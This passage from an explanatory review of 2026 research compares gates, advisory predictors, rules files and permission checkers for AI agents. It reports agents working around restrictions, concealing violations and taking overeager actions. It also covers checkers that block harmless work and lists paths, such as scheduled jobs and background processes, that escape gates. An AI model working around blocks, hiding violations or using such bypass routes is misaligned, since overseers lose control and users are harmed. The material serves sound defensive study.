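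Rules that depend on earlier steps cause problems if the program fixes the list of tools at the start. Salesforce avoids this with conditions based on variables that change during the conversation, so the tools for managing orders appear once the customer has verified their identity. But the required step can also depend on the argument passed to the tool. If an agent may change an order only after reading it, and has read only order 1, it may use the tool on order 1 but not on order 2.

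Such rules come up often in customer service. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Five Qwen models worked as agents for a simulated shop, airline and phone company, and the gate stopped 1,702 of their calls. Of these, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation, 268 concerned something the customer didn't own, and 411 skipped a required earlier step, such as authenticating the customer. A list of tools can't express the ownership rule, because ownership depends on which order or account the agent names.

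Another 551 calls were invalid, nearly all because phone-company agents called tools that belonged to the customer's device and weren't on the agents' list. A program that hides a tool therefore also has to reject calls to it.

A second test by Sankar and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much blunt restrictions interfere with legitimate tasks. Attackers tried to misuse the agents, and the gate let the agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The phone company's tasks rarely required changes, so success on them stayed at about 75% while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Hiding every tool that changes something would probably have similar effects.

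### Advice and a gate on the same agents

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared advice with a gate that used the same kind of information. In both cases, a model predicts what a proposed action will lead to and whether it will break a safety rule. They tested three arrangements:

1. *No prediction.* The agent relies on its own judgement.
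2. *Advice.* The agent may ask for a prediction before it acts, and may ignore the answer.
3. *Gate.* The system gets a prediction for every eligible action and blocks the action if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then receives feedback and proposes a revised action, which goes through the same check.

Each of four models served as the agent and, by default, also made the predictions. The first environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with limits on tools, resources and information sharing. Each cell in the table shows safety adherence, which falls with each violation, followed by task completion, both scored out of 100.

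| Digital workflows | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised safety adherence for all four models. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, 10.1 points, but lost 8.4 points of task completion. Advice made two models safer and two less safe.

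Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers ran the Qwen3.5-27B experiment three times, each with a different model making the predictions, and the agent scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 without any prediction. Across the three versions, advice lowered its safety adherence by 3.4 to 5.9 points, and the gate raised it by 2.7 to 8.3 points.

The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. Here the first number is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the benchmark could confirm it did so safely. The second is the percentage in which the agent completed the task, whether or not the benchmark could confirm it was safe.

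| Household tasks | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 / 77.6 | 24.2 / 77.6 | 22.4 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 / 96.2 | 20.0 / 96.8 | 33.0 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 / 98.7 | 28.9 / 96.6 | 21.2 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 / 97.5 | 22.0 / 95.0 | 26.0 / 94.0 |

Only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly did better with the gate, and GLM-5.3-Flash did worse. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in these tasks, yet its rate of confirmed safe success was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. The advice can't have caused that drop, so differences of this size may come from chance or from having an extra tool available.

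The gate also made agents use far more tokens. In the digital workflows, they used about 135,000 tokens per task without predictions, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate, which is 6.3 times the number without predictions. In the household tasks, the gate roughly tripled token use.

Agents didn't use the advice well. In the digital workflows, they asked for a prediction in only 25% to 47% of tasks, depending on the model. They usually changed their next action after a prediction, but by the researchers' count at most 20% of these changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further. The predictors missed many risky actions, especially those several steps ahead, so relying on them in this way may explain how advice can make an agent less safe.

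Zhao and colleagues then replaced the explanations that the gate gave Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text. Safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as evidence that agents don't base their decisions on what the predictions mean. But the gate still used the original risk judgements, so it could block risky actions. A simpler reading is that the blocking made the agent safer and the explanations helped it finish its task.

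Reversing the risk judgements as well raised safety adherence to 90.1 and cut task completion to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule, so its safety score is hard to interpret without its completion score.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also compared safeguards on a single agent, built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The safeguards were a *guard*, a separate model that judges whether events are risky, and a *harness*, a set of written safety principles, lessons from past tasks and permission rules around the agent. The agent worked through 1,024 tasks, more than half of which included an attack.

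| Safeguards | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| Fixed harness and guard | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Harness updated after each task, fixed guard | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Harness updated and guard retrained | 14.0% | 76.1% |

With the fixed harness and guard together, the agent produced about as many unsafe outcomes as with a guard alone, but it completed many more tasks. This resembles the effect of the explanations in the previous experiment. The larger gains came from updating the harness. Those updates used the benchmark's own verdict on each completed task, and a company that deploys an agent may not have such a reliable verdict. Neither experiment compared all four places for a check.

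### Written rules for coding agents

Coding agents usually get advice from an instruction file. Claude Code, for example, reads CLAUDE.md, where a developer might write "never commit secrets or tokens". The model decides how to apply such a rule, but the program itself enforces built-in controls, such as a setting that blocks a particular command.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found that built-in controls could enforce about 4% to 16% of their security rules, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. A control can block a specific command for viewing credentials, but no built-in control can check the contents of a commit for secrets, so a rule against committing them depends on the model unless the developer writes extra code. Claude Code doesn't show developers which rules it will enforce, so a developer can write "never"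 and wrongly assume that the program will block the action. The percentages apply only to rules that Yan's search found, and in a sample of files it found about two-thirds of the eligible rules.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare a rules file with a gate. Three coding agents worked on tasks that gave them a chance to cross a limit, for example by using a forbidden route to a service. With the gate in place, agents rarely tried to do so (5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it), and the gate blocked every such request. With no gate, and a neutral file of the same length in place of the rules file, agents crossed a limit in 4 of 60 runs.

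The experiment can't show whether the rules file alone would have kept the agents within the limits. A mistake in the experiment's script meant that every agent with the rules file was also behind the gate in three of the four kinds of test.

The file also unexpectedly lowered the hidden-test score of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from 99.0% to 67.7%. It contained rules to protect against duplicate requests and to do exactly what the task required. These rules conflicted on some tasks, and Codex CLI added the protection anyway. The scores of the other three agents in this part of the experiment changed by less than 2.5 points.

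### How often gates make mistakes

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that can now decide these requests for them. Fixed rules allow read-only tools, and the program also allows edits to files inside the project. A language model checks most other actions, including shell commands.

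The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. The checker first makes a quick decision to allow or block the call. If it chooses to block, it reasons about the case before making a final decision.

| Error | Quick answer only | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
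| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first would block, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It also lets through some actions that the first stage rightly stopped.

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change isn't consent to overwrite the project's history.

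Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the gate with human approval. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had answered 50 or more requests blocked about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

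Miss rates can be much higher when the user's request is vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They recorded the actions the agents proposed, then gave the same actions to the checkers again, with and without a sentence stating which items the agent could change.

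| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The results in the first column are less bad than they look, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't say to leave other people's files alone. A checker can't enforce an unstated rule, but it could block the action or ask the user when the scope is unclear.

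Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second stage of the check and the program blocks any action that doesn't get a verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Codex still approved some forbidden actions because it combines two ratings, one for how clearly the user authorised the action and one for how much harm it could do. When the scope was stated, the checker rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. The checker therefore let lower risk make up for poor authorisation, as a penalty design does, even though it was meant to act as a gate.

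A gate with formal rules avoids this kind of misjudgement. Sankar and colleagues proved that their gate allows a call only if it satisfies the written policy. The customer-service agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the gate and none with it.

The formal policy can still be incomplete. A language-model judge that compared the conversations with the full policy in ordinary English flagged 9.7% of those without the gate and 6.5% of those with the gate and feedback. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements that the formal policy left out. A gate on tool calls also can't prevent harm from what the agent tells the customer.

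### Telling the agent as well as the checker

The sentence about scope affected the agents even more than it did the checkers. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the sentence in the user's request, and none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's runs, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with forbidden changes. The share of tasks with the right final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

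Advice did better than a gate here, since checkers with the same information still missed 8% to 26% of forbidden actions. The advice probably worked so well because it was a correct and complete rule in the user's request, whereas the advice in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues was an unreliable prediction that the agent had to ask for.

The tasks also gave the agents no reason to break the rule once they knew it. These results don't show what would happen if an attacker told the agent to ignore the scope or if the stated scope were wrong.

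### Actions that no gate checks

A gate's miss rate covers only the actions that reach the gate. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compare eight arrangements, from no check to a monitor in the operating system's kernel. A gateway in front of the tools checks only the calls that go through it. A check inside the agent's program covers the calls that program sends, but not everything that happens as a result.

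Five paths escape every arrangement except the kernel monitor:

- A tool reads a file or opens a connection directly from inside the agent's program.
- The agent contacts a helper program on the same computer, which acts for it or passes the request on.
- The agent gives a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A process keeps running in the background after the call that started it has ended.
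- A tool server sends a request back to the agent's program.

For example, the hotel agent could schedule a script that books B overnight. A gate on the booking tool wouldn't see that booking.

A kernel monitor can in principle observe nearly everything the agent's program does, but it detects much less of what each action means. It can detect that the program connected to the hotel's website, but not which room it booked. Toyoda and colleagues derived most of these results by analysing the designs, and their test runs covered only 4 of the 15 paths. A real monitor also observes only the kinds of event its developers set it up to watch.

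### What agents do after a refusal

When a gate blocks a call, the agent can stop, ask the user, revise the call or try something else. Auto mode returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and tells it to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Even with this limit, if a gate misses 17% of forbidden calls and its errors are independent, at least one of three forbidden attempts would get through 43% of the time.

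Agents often get no explanation for a block because it comes from the computer they are working on. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents tasks under strict limits on network access, files and system privileges. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out through ordinary error messages.

Every agent did worse, but some mainly succeeded less often and others mainly became more expensive. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its cost per task rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 points and its cost rose by 167%.

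In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Few agents gave up early, even though 7 of the 89 tasks had no solution within the limits. An agent that recognised such a task could have stopped and reported the problem.

Explaining a refusal helps somewhat. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of actions that the gate first refused but agents later completed, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

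They also tested a method much like action projection. When the problem lay in a call's arguments, a program searched for a small change that would make the call permissible and proved that the policy allowed the result. It found one for 88 of 252 calls, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method, which the policy allows but the customer may not have wanted. The researchers ran the search on recorded refusals after the conversations had ended, so they couldn't measure whether it would help agents finish their tasks.

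Revising a plan matters most when an attacker has slipped a harmful instruction into a legitimate task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a system in which a guard reads the agent's plan before each action. The guard can let the agent proceed, tell it to refuse the whole task, or explain what is wrong and ask for a new plan, which it then checks again.

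Sun and colleagues tested this with four models as agents, with the attacker's instruction in either the user's request or a tool's output. They also put the guard from ToolSafe, an earlier system, into the same loop. That guard only judges whether a step is safe or unsafe. The table shows averages over the four agents and both kinds of attack.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
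|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% |
| ToolSafe's guard | 8% | 16% |
| TRIAD's guard | 10% | 69% |

With TRIAD's guard, agents completed more than four times as many of the users' tasks as with ToolSafe's guard, but slightly more attacks succeeded. The two guards were trained differently, so the option to revise may not explain the whole difference. An agent that refuses a contaminated task avoids the attack but lets the attacker block the user's work.

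### Priorities written for the model

A permission check can block a call, but whether the agent then stops or looks for a way around the block depends largely on the model. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that in most of the unintended actions it had investigated, its models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, from September 2026, would have a model fail a task rather than work around a rule, which gives permission strict priority over task completion. If B were the last room available, the hotel agent would have to book nothing and tell the traveller.

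Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, combines filtering and weighing. A few hard constraints rule out certain actions whatever their benefits, as in filter-then-rank. The model is meant to weigh most other considerations against each other, which is closer to a penalty design without fixed weights. A model can always satisfy constraints that only forbid actions, because it can decline to act. Weighing is more useful when rules conflict or when nobody foresaw the situation, but it also allows a strong enough reason to override a rule.

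This kind of document describes what the developer wants, but training may not achieve it. Training can also teach a model to conceal violations, as in the Gemini run described earlier.

A test that Anthropic commissioned gives some idea of how well models resist attacks without a gate. The testing company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read, using 72 scenarios and trying each one ten times. Anthropic reports these results:

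| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The difference between the models without a gate was larger than the improvement from either gate. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they weren't designed to work especially well on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured resistance to outsiders' instructions, so a model can do well on it and still work around a restriction to finish a task for its own user.
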